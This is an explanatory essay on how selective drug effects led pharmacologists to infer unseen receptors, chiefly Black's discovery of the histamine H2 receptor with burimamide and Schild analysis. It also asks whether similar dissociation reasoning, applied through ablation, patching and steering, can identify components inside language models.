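# Inferring hidden components from selective drug effects, and whether the method works on language models

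## What does it mean to infer a component from a selective effect?

Inference from selective effects is a way of working out a system's parts by observing what happens when something interferes with it. A researcher gives a drug, studies an injured brain or switches off a piece of a computer program. If one response stops while another continues, the researcher concludes that the two depend on different parts. Pharmacologists used this reasoning to argue that receptors, the molecules to which hormones and drugs bind, existed decades before anyone isolated one. Neuropsychologists use it to infer the parts of the mind from the effects of brain injury. More recently, researchers have applied it in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained neural networks compute their outputs, and in particular to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

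An early case from pharmacology shows the inference in its simplest form. In work published in 1905, the Cambridge physiologist John Newport Langley injected nicotine into an anaesthetised rooster, and certain leg muscles contracted, making the legs stick out stiffly. Curare, a plant poison, relaxed the muscles again. According to *A binding question* (Maehle, 2009), a history of the receptor idea, the two drugs opposed each other even after Langley had cut the nerves to the muscles and let the nerves degenerate, so the drugs had to be acting on the muscle itself. Yet a muscle that curare had relaxed still contracted when Langley applied an electric current.

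Curare had stopped the muscle's response to nicotine but not to the current. If the drug had disabled the machinery of contraction, it should have stopped both responses. Langley concluded that the drugs acted on some other substance in the muscle cell, which passes stimuli on to the contractile material. He called it the "receptive substance", though nobody had seen it.

### Single and double dissociations

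A pattern like Langley's is a dissociation, in which an intervention changes one response and leaves another largely unchanged. On its own, a dissociation is fairly weak evidence for separate parts, because one response may simply be easier to disrupt than the other. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber raised this problem in 1955 about the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain. Damage there impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) explains Teuber's worry that, even if a patient could still tell things apart by touch, sight might merely be more vulnerable. He therefore asked for a second patient, with damage somewhere else and the opposite pattern.

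| | Telling things apart by sight | Telling things apart by touch |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the temporal lobes | impaired | spared |
| Damage to another area | spared | impaired |

The upper row alone is a single dissociation. The two rows together make a double dissociation, in which one intervention impairs response A but not B, and another impairs B but not A. The lower row rules out Teuber's worry that touch is just more resistant to damage than sight, because damage that spares sight should then spare touch as well.

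A double dissociation does not logically imply separate functions, as the neuropsychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out in 1968. Teuber therefore went too far in treating it as what "conclusive proof" of separate functions required. Davies agrees with Weiskrantz, but doubts that practising neuropsychologists ever relied on a rule that one implies the other. He thinks that, like other scientists, they look for the best available explanation of the data. If so, a double dissociation is persuasive only to the extent that rival explanations are poor, and researchers have to look for those rivals in each case.

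Teuber's definition required the two patients to have damage in different places. Cognitive neuropsychologists later dropped that condition because they were studying the parts of the mind, wherever in the brain those might be. "Component" should likewise be defined without regard to location, as a part of a system that does a specifiable job and that an experimenter can act on separately. A component need not be a single neuron or be confined to one place.

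### Receptors, drugs and doses

Drugs have an advantage over brain injuries as experimental tools because the experimenter can vary the dose. Pharmacologists have built most of their vocabulary around this.

A receptor is the molecule to which a hormone or drug binds to start a cell's response. A substance that activates a receptor is an agonist, as nicotine was in Langley's rooster. A partial agonist activates the receptor less than fully, even when it occupies every receptor in the tissue. An antagonist reduces an agonist's effect. A competitive antagonist, such as curare, does this by occupying the same site as the agonist. A functional antagonist opposes the effect by acting elsewhere. For example, adrenaline acts on its own receptors to widen airways that histamine has narrowed.

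Pharmacologists plot the size of a response against the dose, usually on a logarithmic scale, and get an S-shaped dose-response curve. Small doses do little, then the response climbs over a fairly narrow range of doses and levels off. Two features of the curve, potency and efficacy, are easy to confuse. Potency is how little of a drug is needed to produce a given effect, and pharmacologists often express it as the dose that produces half the maximum response. Efficacy is the largest effect the drug can produce at any dose.

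An antagonist's effect on the curve is also evidence of where it acts. According to the Pharmacology Education Project, an online teaching resource, a competitive antagonist shifts the agonist's curve to the right, so each level of response takes more agonist, but enough agonist still produces the full response. An antagonist that works by other means can lower the maximum response, so that no amount of agonist restores it. Someone who tested only one dose of agonist could not tell these two cases apart.

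A single dose also can't show how selective a drug is. Noradrenaline speeds up the heart through one type of receptor and widens the airways through another, but widening the airways takes about ten times the concentration. At a low dose, the drug therefore appears to affect only the heart. According to the same resource, selectivity is always relative, and it is clinically useful only when a drug's impact at the two sites differs by a factor of 100 or more. A dissociation may therefore reflect only the dose the experimenter tested.

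"Dissociation" has two unrelated meanings here. Single and double dissociations are patterns in the results of experiments, but chemists also use the word for a drug molecule coming off its receptor, and they measure that tendency with a dissociation constant. For a competitive antagonist the constant is KB, which the glossary of the Pharmacology Education Project defines as the concentration that would occupy half the receptors at equilibrium. With no agonist present, an antagonist at concentration B occupies a fraction B / (B + KB) of the receptors, which is half when B equals KB and nine tenths when B is nine times KB. A lower KB means tighter binding.

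### The visible parts of a language model

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each possible next token is. Almost all current models share a design called the transformer. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes this design. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, then passes the list through a stack of layers that each modify it. The list, as it changes from layer to layer, is called the residual stream.

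Every layer contains two blocks, an attention block and a feed-forward block, which researchers also call an MLP (for multilayer perceptron). Each block computes something from the current state of the stream and adds the result back in. Leaving out some rescaling steps, one layer does this:

state after attention = state + attention(state)

state after MLP = state after attention + MLP(state after attention)

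Each block only adds to the state, so the final state is the sum of the starting values and every block's contribution. A researcher can therefore remove one contribution and see how the output changes. Later blocks compute their contributions from the altered state, so removing one contribution can change others too.

An attention block consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head carries information between positions in the text. For the current token, it assigns a weight to each token up to that point and adds a weighted mixture of information from them. The MLP processes each token's state separately, using neurons that often number in the thousands per layer. Each neuron computes one number from the state, called its activation, and adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the stream in proportion to that activation.

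One way researchers intervene on these parts is ablation, which removes a part's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to its average, or to the value it takes on another input. Another is activation patching, which copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another to see how the output changes. In a well-known experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, researchers added noise to the words "Space Needle" until the model no longer answered "Seattle", then restored internal states from a run without the noise to see which ones brought the answer back.

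Steering adds a chosen direction, which is a fixed pattern across many numbers, to the model's internal activations while it runs. Researchers often obtain the direction by averaging the model's states over prompts that elicit some behaviour and subtracting the average over prompts that elicit the opposite. If v is the direction and α the strength, the state z becomes z + αv. The strength α is much like a dose, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that ablations and patches are also doses, usually uncalibrated ones.

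### Three conclusions from one result

A selective effect can support conclusions of very different strength, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

The weakest conclusion is that the two responses do not depend in the same way on one shared quantity. In photography, there is a case where this is true but no stronger conclusion is. Underexposing a photograph loses detail in the shadows but keeps it in the bright areas, and overexposing it does the reverse. This is a double dissociation, since the two interventions produce opposite patterns. But only one quantity varied, the amount of light that reached the film, and the two kinds of detail respond to it in opposite ways. *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* (Dunn and Kirsner, 1988) makes the general point for psychology that a theorist can devise a single process that mimics either a single or a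 double dissociation.

The claim that at least two separable causal factors exist is stronger. It means that an experimenter could in principle change one factor while holding the other fixed, and so change one response without the other. Making this claim requires ruling out explanations like the photographic one. Even then, a causal factor can be almost anything. For example, a drug might stop a response in one tissue but not in another because the second tissue contains an enzyme that destroys the drug. The receptor and the enzyme are separable factors, so a pharmacologist would be right to infer two factors but wrong to infer a second receptor.

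The most ambitious conclusion is that there is a distinct component that researchers can find and then recognise in other settings, such as a different tissue, kind of input or method of intervention. In 1943 Henry Dale, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on chemical transmission between nerves, doubted that researchers who spoke of receptors had established this much. Adrenaline affects only some cells, so those cells must have some special affinity for it. Dale suspected that saying they had "adrenaline-receptors" merely restated this in other words.

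Dale's objection seems correct against an argument from one selective effect. The word "receptor" adds something only when it leads to a result that the first observation did not already contain. According to Maehle, this is roughly how pharmacologists came to accept receptors. Raymond Ahlquist proposed in 1948 that adrenaline acts on two types of receptor, but most of his colleagues began to think receptors were real only after James Black had used that distinction to develop the heart drug propranolol, introduced in 1965. Black then looked for a second histamine receptor on similar grounds. He recalled in *Drugs from Emasculated Hormones* (Black, 1988) that the existing antihistamines blocked histamine's effect on gut muscle but not on stomach acid.

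Recent experiments on language models need to be interpreted with the same care. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) applies tests derived from the study of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, to models with damaged parts. Damage to attention blocks and damage to feed-forward blocks produced different profiles of symptoms, with feed-forward damage pushing the output towards vague content, formulaic strings and drift from the prompt. The two kinds of block evidently contribute differently, but this does not show that either contains a particular linguistic ability, and the paper does not equate them with areas of the human brain. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to claiming components by reporting discrete circuits for functions such as grammatical fluency. It also reports that the different impairments are highly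 entangled, so it is unclear where one component would end and the next begin.

### An unseen part and an unknown division

Langley and his successors argued about receptors without being able to see them. As late as 1964, the Dutch pharmacologist D. K. de Jongh compared the receptor to "a beautiful but remote lady" who had answered many of the pharmacologist's letters but whom he could not claim to have met. But a receptor is a molecule, so once biochemists had learned to isolate such molecules, they could check whether an inferred receptor existed.

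With a language model, the situation is nearly the reverse. A researcher who has the model's files can read every number in it, record every activation, and change any value. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that biological systems do not allow this degree of access and control. But nobody knows how to divide the model into its working parts. Engineers build the network from layers, heads and neurons, but nothing forces training to give each unit one job. The paper collects evidence that training often does not: single neurons and attention heads respond to several kinds of input, and some representations may span several layers. One common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. These directions are nearly at right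 angles, so the features interfere little with one another.

We can observe everything in a system and still not know how it divides into components. Biologists have mapped all the neurons and connections of the worm *C. elegans*, but the map was not enough to explain how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024).

There may be no single right way to divide a network into components. Sharkey and colleagues ask how best to carve a network "at its joints", which suggests that natural divisions exist. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question that assumption in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. One of their examples is the sparse autoencoder, which re-describes a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The number of features depends on the experimenter's choices, and researchers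 have no principled basis for preferring one set. Williams and colleagues do not find this alarming. They note that biologists study organs, cells or molecules depending on the question, and they judge a division of a network by how well it helps people explain, predict and control what the network does.

To establish a component in a language model, researchers have to show that it keeps predicting what the model will do on new inputs and under interventions that weren't used to discover it. They have no single step that would settle the question, as isolating the protein does.

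## How did drugs reveal a second histamine receptor?

Histamine is a small molecule that the body's cells release. It contracts the muscle of the gut, makes the stomach secrete acid, speeds up the heart and, in the rat, relaxes the uterus. The antihistamines of the 1940s blocked some of these effects but not others, so some pharmacologists suspected that histamine acts on more than one receptor. Convincing evidence came only in 1972, when James Black and colleagues at the drug company Smith, Kline & French described a drug that blocked the remaining effects. Black had already used much the same approach with adrenaline.

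### Adrenaline as the model

Adrenaline normally raises blood pressure and speeds up the heart. In 1906 Henry Dale reported that ergot alkaloids, drugs from a fungus that grows on rye, turned the rise in pressure into a fall. Ergot did not stop the heart from speeding up, and neither did the anti-adrenaline drugs that came later. Because this was a single dissociation, the heart's response might simply have been harder to block.

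Isoprenaline, a synthetic relative of adrenaline, made that explanation less likely. In 1940 the pharmacologist Heribert Konzett showed that it sped up the heart, widened blood vessels and opened the airways. These were exactly the effects of adrenaline that the blocking drugs failed to suppress, and isoprenaline produced only these. That would be an odd coincidence if the heart were simply harder to block.

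The leading theory of the time, by Walter Cannon and Arturo Rosenblueth, attributed the variety of effects to two messenger substances, sympathin E and sympathin I. According to Black, Ahlquist could not make isoprenaline's effects fit that theory, so in 1948 he proposed two types of adrenaline receptor instead, alpha and beta. On this view, the old blockers acted on alpha receptors, isoprenaline activated beta receptors, and adrenaline activated both.

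If Ahlquist was right, it should have been possible to make a drug that stopped adrenaline from speeding up the heart by blocking beta receptors. Nobody had one in 1958, when Black joined Imperial Chemical Industries to look for it. He and the chemist John Stephenson started from isoprenaline, a selective agonist made by changing adrenaline's structure. They reasoned that a different change might produce a selective antagonist. Their lead was a compound from another company, Eli Lilly, whose chemists had put chlorine atoms on isoprenaline's ring, hoping for a longer-lasting drug for the airways. The compound, DCI, blocked isoprenaline's effects instead. Black at first rejected it because it stimulated whole guinea-pig hearts as strongly as isoprenaline did. DCI was a partial agonist, and a closely related compound without the stimulant effect led to propranolol.

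Black therefore had a rough method when he moved to Smith, Kline & French in 1964. He would alter the natural hormone until he had a selective agonist, then look for a partial agonist, and finally remove its remaining ability to activate the receptor.

### What the antihistamines left open

Histamine reminded Black of adrenaline before the beta blockers, when the available drugs blocked only some of adrenaline's effects. Antihistamines such as mepyramine blocked histamine's effect on gut muscle, but not its stimulation of acid secretion or the heart, or its relaxation of the uterus. Black said he had "no doubts" in 1964 that histamine had its own equivalent of the beta receptor.

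Black was much less sure that blocking it would help patients. Excess acid causes ulcers of the stomach and duodenum, which surgeons treated by removing part of the stomach. Physiologists disagreed about whether histamine normally drove acid secretion. The stomach also makes gastrin, a hormone that powerfully stimulates acid secretion. In *Comparing the stories of beta blockers and histamine*, a Web of Stories interview with a former colleague, Black recalled that some researchers thought gastrin worked by releasing histamine locally, while others thought this was rubbish. If the sceptics were right, a new histamine blocker would not stop gastrin from stimulating acid, and would mainly be useful for settling the argument.

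The pharmacologists A. S. F. Ash and Heinz Schild named the mepyramine-sensitive receptors H1 in 1966. Besides knowing which responses were blocked, they could use Schild's method for measuring how tightly an antagonist binds. Schild had found with it that mepyramine bound with different tightness in the guinea-pig heart and the guinea-pig ileum, the last part of the small intestine. Ash and Schild grouped the ileum with other tissues where mepyramine bound about as tightly. The *histamine receptors review* credits them with naming H2 as well, but Aronson (2020), in *When I Use a Word . . . Nobel prizes in pharmacology*, dates that name to the 1972 paper by Black and colleagues, and Black's own account agrees.

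Pharmacologists had good reasons not to name a second receptor yet. Suppose that mepyramine raises the amount of histamine needed for any response tenfold. A strip of muscle given just enough histamine to contract would now stay relaxed, but a stomach given fifty times the amount it needed would go on making acid as before, even though mepyramine had occupied the same type of receptor in both. Mepyramine might also reach muscle cells more easily than acid-secreting cells. Schild's measurements addressed the first possibility for the heart, but pharmacologists could not test acid secretion outside the living animal.

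Another difficulty was that the antihistamines were a mixed group of compounds that did not resemble histamine, so their structures gave no reason to think that they occupied histamine's site. Even a pharmacologist who accepted H1 knew only that mepyramine did not block the other responses. The heart, uterus and stomach might have shared one second receptor or had three different ones. Histamine might also have acted there indirectly, by releasing some other substance.

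Aronson notes that in 1951 Grossman and colleagues found three compounds that inhibited histamine-stimulated acid secretion in dogs, although two of them stimulated secretion first. This showed that a drug could interfere with some step between histamine and acid, but did not show which step.

### Two methylhistamines that divided the effects

Black's group began by making small changes to histamine. The molecule has a five-membered ring, called imidazole, with a short side chain that ends in nitrogen. They attached a methyl group (one carbon atom with three hydrogens) to each available position on the ring in turn. They then tested every product on the guinea-pig ileum, which contracts when exposed to histamine, and on the right atrium, a heart chamber that keeps beating in a dish and beats faster in response to histamine.

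The molecule had no effect when the methyl group was on either nitrogen of the ring. With the methyl group at position 2, it was less active than histamine and clearly selective for the ileum. Black reported that 4-methylhistamine was nearly half as active as histamine on the atrium and practically inactive on the ileum.

"Half as active" here means that it takes twice as much of the compound as of histamine to produce the same response in the same tissue. Comparing each compound with histamine in the same tissue cancels out differences in the tissues' overall sensitivity. If the heart and the gut had the same receptor, a compound half as active as histamine in one should be roughly half as active in the other, though this is less reliable for partial agonists, whose effects vary with the tissue. Because 2-methylhistamine was relatively more active in the gut and 4-methylhistamine in the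 heart, no general difference between the tissues could explain both results.

An experiment in anaesthetised rats made it less plausible that something in the gut destroyed 4-methylhistamine before it could act, or that the compound could not reach the muscle. Histamine injected into a vein made the stomach wall contract in a quick spasm, and a burst of acid followed. A somewhat larger dose of 4-methylhistamine, injected the same way, produced the same amount of acid but no contraction. Both responses came from the stomach, and the drug reached it through the same blood supply.

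Black's group then extended the comparison to five assays. Two measured contractions that mepyramine blocks, in the guinea-pig ileum and the rat's stomach wall. The other three measured responses that it doesn't block, in the guinea-pig atrium, the rat uterus and the acid-secreting rat stomach. The group also tested a third analogue, in which a 1,2,4-triazole ring replaced imidazole. 2-methylhistamine was selective for the mepyramine-sensitive responses and 4-methylhistamine for the others, while the triazole compound had no significant preference for either group.

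Tests with several agonists showed that the heart, uterus and stomach shared a profile of responses, whereas mepyramine could show only that all three tissues resisted it. Black used this pattern to argue that the non-H1 receptors were a single class. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they differ from H1, since two similar kinds of receptor might also respond alike to three test compounds.

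For a long time, 4-methylhistamine was also nearly all the group had. Black told Web of Stories that it was the "thin gruel" that kept the project going for four years. The chemists made many compounds with altered rings, but none blocked acid secretion.

### The antagonist in the old results

By 1972, according to Aronson, Black's group had screened more than 200 histamine analogues for the ability to block the second receptor. Their lead came from one of the first analogues they made, which they had initially set aside after finding that it stimulated acid secretion.

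Black recalled that he began to wonder whether the group should have spent more time on histamine's side chain and less on its ring. His colleague Michael Parsons looked through their early compounds for any with altered side chains and came back to guanylhistamine. By then the group had changed its screening method. Originally they injected a compound by itself and measured the acid. Now they first infused histamine continuously, so that the stomach was already secreting acid at close to its maximum rate, and then injected the compound in increasing doses. Under these conditions guanylhistamine reduced acid secretion by about 5 per cent.

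A partial agonist should produce a small reduction like this when it is added to a nearly maximal dose of histamine, because it displaces histamine from some receptors and activates them less than histamine did. When given alone, it activates idle receptors and raises the response, which is the only effect the early assay could reveal.

The next compound, which Black called imidazole propylguanidine, had a side chain one carbon atom longer than guanylhistamine's. On the guinea-pig atrium, a high enough dose by itself produced about 80 per cent of histamine's maximum effect. With a nearly maximal concentration of histamine already in the bath, the compound only slowed the atrium, and it reduced the response by at most about 20 per cent. Both curves therefore levelled off at about 80 per cent. Competition for a single site predicts this, because a high enough dose of the compound occupies nearly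 all the receptors whether or not histamine is present. If the compound had slowed the heart by some unrelated route, there would have been no particular reason for the fall to stop at that level.

The analogy with adrenaline had led Black to look for the right kind of compound but to change the wrong part of the molecule. DCI was isoprenaline with a changed ring, and he told Web of Stories that he had thought he would have to change histamine's ring too. Much of the group's chemistry, some of it very difficult, had been work on rings.

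The chemists, under Robin Ganellin, then lengthened the side chain to four carbons and replaced the strongly basic group at its end with a neutral one. The resulting compound, burimamide, blocked histamine's effect on acid secretion and did not act as an agonist in any of the group's assays. Black, Duncan, Durant, Ganellin and Parsons described it in *Nature* in 1972 and proposed the name H2 for the receptor it blocked.

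### How much more histamine does it take?

Mepyramine blocked histamine's effect on the gut but not on the heart, and burimamide did roughly the reverse, which completed a double dissociation. Black's group also used Schild's method to test whether burimamide worked by occupying the site where histamine binds.

The method follows from a simple model in which agonist and antagonist molecules compete for the same receptors, each binding and coming off again. As before, B is the antagonist's concentration and KB its dissociation constant. A and KA are the same quantities for the agonist. Without the antagonist, the agonist occupies this fraction of the receptors:

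A / (A + KA)

With the antagonist present, fewer receptors are free, and the fraction becomes:

A / (A + KA × (1 + B/KB))

The antagonist has the same effect as multiplying KA by 1 + B/KB. To get back to the original occupancy, the experimenter has to multiply the agonist's concentration by the same factor. If equal occupancy by the same agonist gives an equal response, this factor is also the amount by which the dose must rise to restore the response. Pharmacologists call it the dose ratio, and so:

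dose ratio − 1 = B / KB

The equation no longer contains KA or any term for what happens after the agonist binds, such as how occupied receptors produce a heartbeat or a contraction. The experimenter needs to know only how much antagonist is in the bath and how far it has moved the agonist's dose-response curve.

Black published the measured values of KB for burimamide, with histamine as the agonist. The last column here uses the equation to calculate how much more histamine each tissue would need with burimamide at 24 micromolar (µM).

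| Tissue and response | KB for burimamide | Factor by which the histamine dose must rise |
|---|---|---|
| Guinea-pig atrium, faster beating | 7.8 µM | 4.1 |
| Rat uterus, relaxation | 6.6 µM | 4.6 |
| Guinea-pig ileum, contraction | 288 µM | 1.08 |

For the atrium, 24 divided by 7.8 is about 3.1, and adding 1 gives 4.1, so it needs about four times as much histamine as before. The ileum needs only 8 per cent more, which would be hard to detect in an ordinary experiment.

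Hughes and Coret (1975), in *A Quantitative Study of Histamine H2-receptor Blockade by Burimamide in Isolated Atria*, ran nearly the same experiment in another laboratory. Adding 24 µM of burimamide to the bath holding guinea-pig atria raised the concentration of histamine needed for half the maximum effect from about 0.1 to about 0.46 micrograms per millilitre. From this dose ratio of 4.6, they calculated a KB of 24 / 3.6, or 6.7 µM. This agreed with the 7.8 µM (range 6.4 to 9.6) that Black's group had reported. In rabbit atria, Hughes and Coret got 3.7 µM, about half the guinea-pig value. They read both figures off lines fitted by eye, so the difference between the species may not mean much.

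One measurement like this gives a value for KB but doesn't test the model, because any shift in the curve can be converted into a KB. Schild's method tests the model by repeating the measurement at several concentrations of antagonist. If the drugs really compete, doubling the antagonist should double the dose ratio minus 1. With a KB of 7.8 µM, for example, the dose ratio should be 2 at 7.8 µM of burimamide, 3 at 15.6 µM and 5 at 31.2 µM. A graph of the logarithm of (dose ratio − 1) against the logarithm of B should be a straight line with a slope of 1. The agonist's curves should also move to the right without changing shape or losing height. Burimamide passed these tests on the atrium, as propranolol had against adrenaline.

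### Why agreement between tissues counted for more than selectivity

Burimamide was not especially selective. Its KB in the gut was about 37 times its KB in the heart, well short of the hundredfold difference that the Pharmacology Education Project considers clinically useful. The similarity of the KB values in the heart and the uterus was stronger evidence for a second receptor than the size of the difference between the heart and the gut.

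A drug can work in one tissue and not in another for many reasons. For example, a drug that slowed the heart by interfering with its pacemaker would oppose histamine there and have no effect on the gut, but that difference would not be evidence about histamine receptors. If burimamide competes with histamine for a receptor, however, KB depends only on how tightly burimamide binds to that receptor, so it should be the same in any tissue that has the receptor, whatever the tissue does in response.

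Comparing the heart and the uterus was a demanding test because histamine makes the atrium beat faster but relaxes the uterus, and the two tissues came from different species. The values were 7.8 µM in the atrium and 6.6 µM in the uterus, a difference well within the uncertainty of the measurement. A drug that merely suppressed heart muscle would not be expected to oppose the relaxation of the uterus, let alone at about the same concentration.

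As a further check, the researchers changed the agonist. With 4-methylhistamine in place of histamine, KB was 7.2 µM, and with 2-methylhistamine it was 6.9 µM. The three agonists differ in potency, so producing the same response took a different amount of each. Burimamide multiplied that amount by nearly the same factor for each agonist, as expected if all three compete with it for one receptor. Although 2-methylhistamine mainly stimulates the gut, its weaker effect on the other tissues evidently came from the same receptor as histamine's.

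The comparison between heart and uterus leaves open one rival explanation, that burimamide acted on some later step both tissues share. A plausible candidate was cyclic AMP, a small molecule that carries signals inside cells. Hughes and Coret cite several reports that, in the heart, histamine stimulates the enzyme that makes cyclic AMP. Mitznegg, Schubert and Fuchs (1975), in *Relations between the effects of histamine, pheniramin and metiamide on spontaneous motility*, found that histamine raised cyclic AMP in the rat uterus by up to 92 per cent as the muscle relaxed. Metiamide, burimamide's successor, prevented both changes, while the H1 blocker pheniramine prevented neither. A drug that simply stopped cells from making cyclic AMP might have produced the same results.

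Like histamine, isoprenaline stimulates the heart and raises cyclic AMP there, but it acts through beta receptors, so it could be used to test where burimamide acts. Hughes and Coret found that burimamide did not weaken the atria's response to isoprenaline. Conversely, in whole guinea-pig hearts, a beta blocker prevented isoprenaline's effects on contraction and cyclic AMP but not histamine's. Burimamide must therefore have acted before the point where the two pathways join. Langley used the same reasoning with curare and the electric current.

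Hughes and Coret pointed out that neither their graphs nor Schild's method could distinguish complete from partial competition. An antagonist that bound elsewhere on the receptor and made histamine bind less tightly could produce similar curves at low doses. They relied instead on chemistry, since burimamide resembles histamine so closely that it would be surprising if the two did not share a site. They also found that the competitive model failed at higher concentrations. Up to 47 µM, burimamide only shifted the histamine curve in rabbit atria. At 94 µM it also lowered the estimated maximum response by 47 per cent, which pure competition cannot do.

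High concentrations of burimamide also unexpectedly made the atria beat slightly faster, even before any histamine was added. Hughes and Coret thought that the drug might be a very weak agonist, or that it might release the heart's own stimulants. Hood, Smy and Weetman (1975), in *An Indirect Sympathomimetic Effect of Burimamide on Kitten Isolated Atria*, found evidence for the second explanation. From 34 µM upwards, burimamide increased the force and rate of beating in kitten atria. Propranolol reduced the effect. Treating the kittens a day earlier with reserpine, which empties the stores of noradrenaline in nerve endings, prevented it. Metiamide blocks the same histamine receptor, H2, but did not stimulate the atria, so the effect was peculiar to burimamide and unrelated to H2.

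Black drew a practical rule from cases of this kind. He called an antagonist that acts at the hormone's own site "syntopic", from the Greek for "same place", and contrasted it with a functional antagonist. Once pharmacologists have shown that a drug is a syntopic antagonist of a uniform class of receptors, its effects in one tissue are a guide to its effects in others, whereas the effects of a functional antagonist have to be worked out tissue by tissue. But the same molecule can be a syntopic antagonist at one receptor and a functional antagonist at another. Black's remedy was to collect several antagonists with different chemical structures but the same action on the receptor. Their side effects are unlikely to coincide, so any effect they all have is probably due to the receptor.

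### Metiamide and the argument about gastrin

Burimamide was too weak and too poorly absorbed to be a useful medicine. Ganellin's chemists changed the side chain again and added a methyl group at position 4 of the ring; a methyl group there had made histamine selective for the second receptor. The resulting drug, metiamide, was more potent and better absorbed, but it proved toxic. One further substitution gave cimetidine, the first H2 blocker to become an established ulcer drug.

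Metiamide allowed Black to test whether gastrin works through histamine. He used three stimulants of acid secretion: histamine; pentagastrin, a synthetic substitute for gastrin; and carbachol, which imitates acetylcholine, the transmitter of the nerves that stimulate the stomach. In rats, metiamide inhibited the acid produced by pentagastrin as effectively as that produced by histamine, but it was much less effective against carbachol. The stomach could evidently still make acid in the presence of metiamide, so the drug had not disabled the secretory mechanism itself.

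Black was not satisfied with the natural conclusion that gastrin acts by releasing histamine, because the complete dose-response curves were more complicated. He measured them in dogs with Heidenhain pouches, which are parts of the stomach surgically separated from the rest so that researchers can collect the acid. Metiamide moved the histamine curve to the right without lowering it, as a competitive antagonist should. It changed the carbachol curve relatively little. But it moved the pentagastrin curve to the right and also lowered it, so that no dose of pentagastrin could restore acid secretion to its former maximum.

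A lowered maximum usually means that an antagonist is not competing with the agonist. Metiamide might have been opposing gastrin through some separate action, and Black said he could not rule this out at the time. He did not know what the curve would look like if metiamide blocked gastrin only by blocking the histamine that gastrin released.

The pattern was at least reproducible. *Displacement by metiamide of the dose-response curves to pentagastrin and methacholine* (1975) reports the same experiment in conscious rats with Heidenhain pouches, using pentagastrin and methacholine, another drug that imitates acetylcholine. Metiamide shifted both curves to the right but lowered the maximum only for pentagastrin. Other researchers found the same difference in other species and with other H2 blockers, so it was unlikely to be a nonspecific side effect of metiamide.

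Black later worked out how indirect action would affect the curves. A researcher can always overcome a competitive blocker by injecting more histamine, but not always by injecting more pentagastrin, because the stomach can release only a limited amount of histamine, and beyond a certain dose pentagastrin doesn't increase that amount.

An example with invented numbers shows how this lowers the curve. Suppose that acid secretion, as a fraction of the greatest possible rate, is H / (H + 1), where H is the amount of histamine at the receptors in arbitrary units, and that pentagastrin can release at most 9 units. Its maximum effect is then 9 / 10, or 90 per cent. Enough metiamide to make the dose ratio 10 changes secretion to H / (H + 10). Injected histamine can still produce 90 per cent if the researcher raises it from 9 units to 90. But pentagastrin can still release only 9 units, so its maximum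 falls to 9 / 19, or about 47 per cent.

The curve also moves to the right. If histamine release follows the usual saturating curve, the dose of pentagastrin that produces half of its own maximum effect becomes about five times larger in this example. So when the experimenter plots acid against pentagastrin instead of histamine, a purely competitive antagonist lowers the curve and shifts it to the right, as Black had seen in the dogs.

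This showed only that indirect action could explain the curves, not that it did. Black next tested the model on a case where pharmacologists already knew the answer. Tyramine stimulates the heart indirectly, by releasing noradrenaline, which then acts on beta receptors. In 1980, Black, Jenkinson and Kenakin reported that propranolol, which competes with noradrenaline for these receptors, inhibited tyramine in the same way that metiamide inhibited pentagastrin, and that no amount of tyramine restored the full effect.

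In 1985, Black and colleagues ran a stricter test. They modelled the path from gastrin to acid as two steps, in which gastrin releases histamine and histamine then stimulates acid secretion. Using this model, they estimated the KB of an H2 blocker from the lowered pentagastrin curves alone and got the correct value. That is hard to explain if the drug opposed gastrin by some separate action. The lowered maximum had at first counted against the idea that gastrin works by releasing histamine in the stomach, but this result made it some of the better evidence for that idea.

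### A response that needed both blockers

When Black's group gave the H2 blockers to human volunteers, acid secretion fell as the group expected. Histamine also widens blood vessels, which makes the skin flush and the eyes redden. The group followed standard practice and gave volunteers mepyramine before injecting histamine, but to their surprise, the volunteers' skin and eyes still reddened markedly. Burimamide then eliminated the reddening.

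On its own, that result would suggest that histamine widens blood vessels through H2 receptors. But in the group's laboratory experiments, burimamide without mepyramine had not affected this response. Black concluded that both kinds of receptor were involved and that blocking the response required both drugs. This explained why, in the 1940s, Björn Folkow and colleagues had found that an antihistamine only partly prevented histamine from widening blood vessels in cats. They had suggested at the time that histamine acted on more than one receptor.

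Histamine widens blood vessels through both receptors. In 1964 Black had listed this effect, along with acid secretion and the faster heartbeat, among those that antihistamines do not block. The reasoning that worked for the other two would have linked it to the second receptor alone. The experiment showed that both receptors were involved only because the volunteers had already taken mepyramine. If the group had given them burimamide by itself and seen no change, the obvious conclusion would have been that H2 receptors have nothing to do with blood vessels.

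## When did drug evidence point to the wrong receptors?

Pharmacologists inferred receptors from the effects of drugs for decades before they could check their conclusions independently. The check became possible when molecular biologists learned to clone the genes for receptors, which means finding and copying them. Researchers can put a cloned gene into cells that lack the receptor and see whether the cells start to respond to drugs as predicted. They can also breed knockout mice, in which the gene no longer works, and see which responses are missing.

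Histamine and adrenaline receptors belong to the same large family, the G-protein-coupled receptors, or GPCRs. Each is a protein that crosses the cell's outer membrane seven times. When a hormone binds to it, the protein changes shape and activates signalling molecules inside the cell, usually G proteins.

### What became of H1, H2 and H3

Cloning confirmed both histamine receptors that Black's generation had inferred. Researchers described the human genes for H1 and H2 in the early 1990s, about twenty years after burimamide (Thurmond, 2015, *The histamine H4 receptor*).

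In 1983 Jean-Charles Schwartz's group in Paris found that histamine reduced its own release from slices of rat brain, and that drugs affected this response in a pattern that fitted neither the H1 nor the H2 receptor. The group proposed a third receptor, H3. Biologists then looked for its gene among sequences resembling those of H1 and H2, but did not find it for years.

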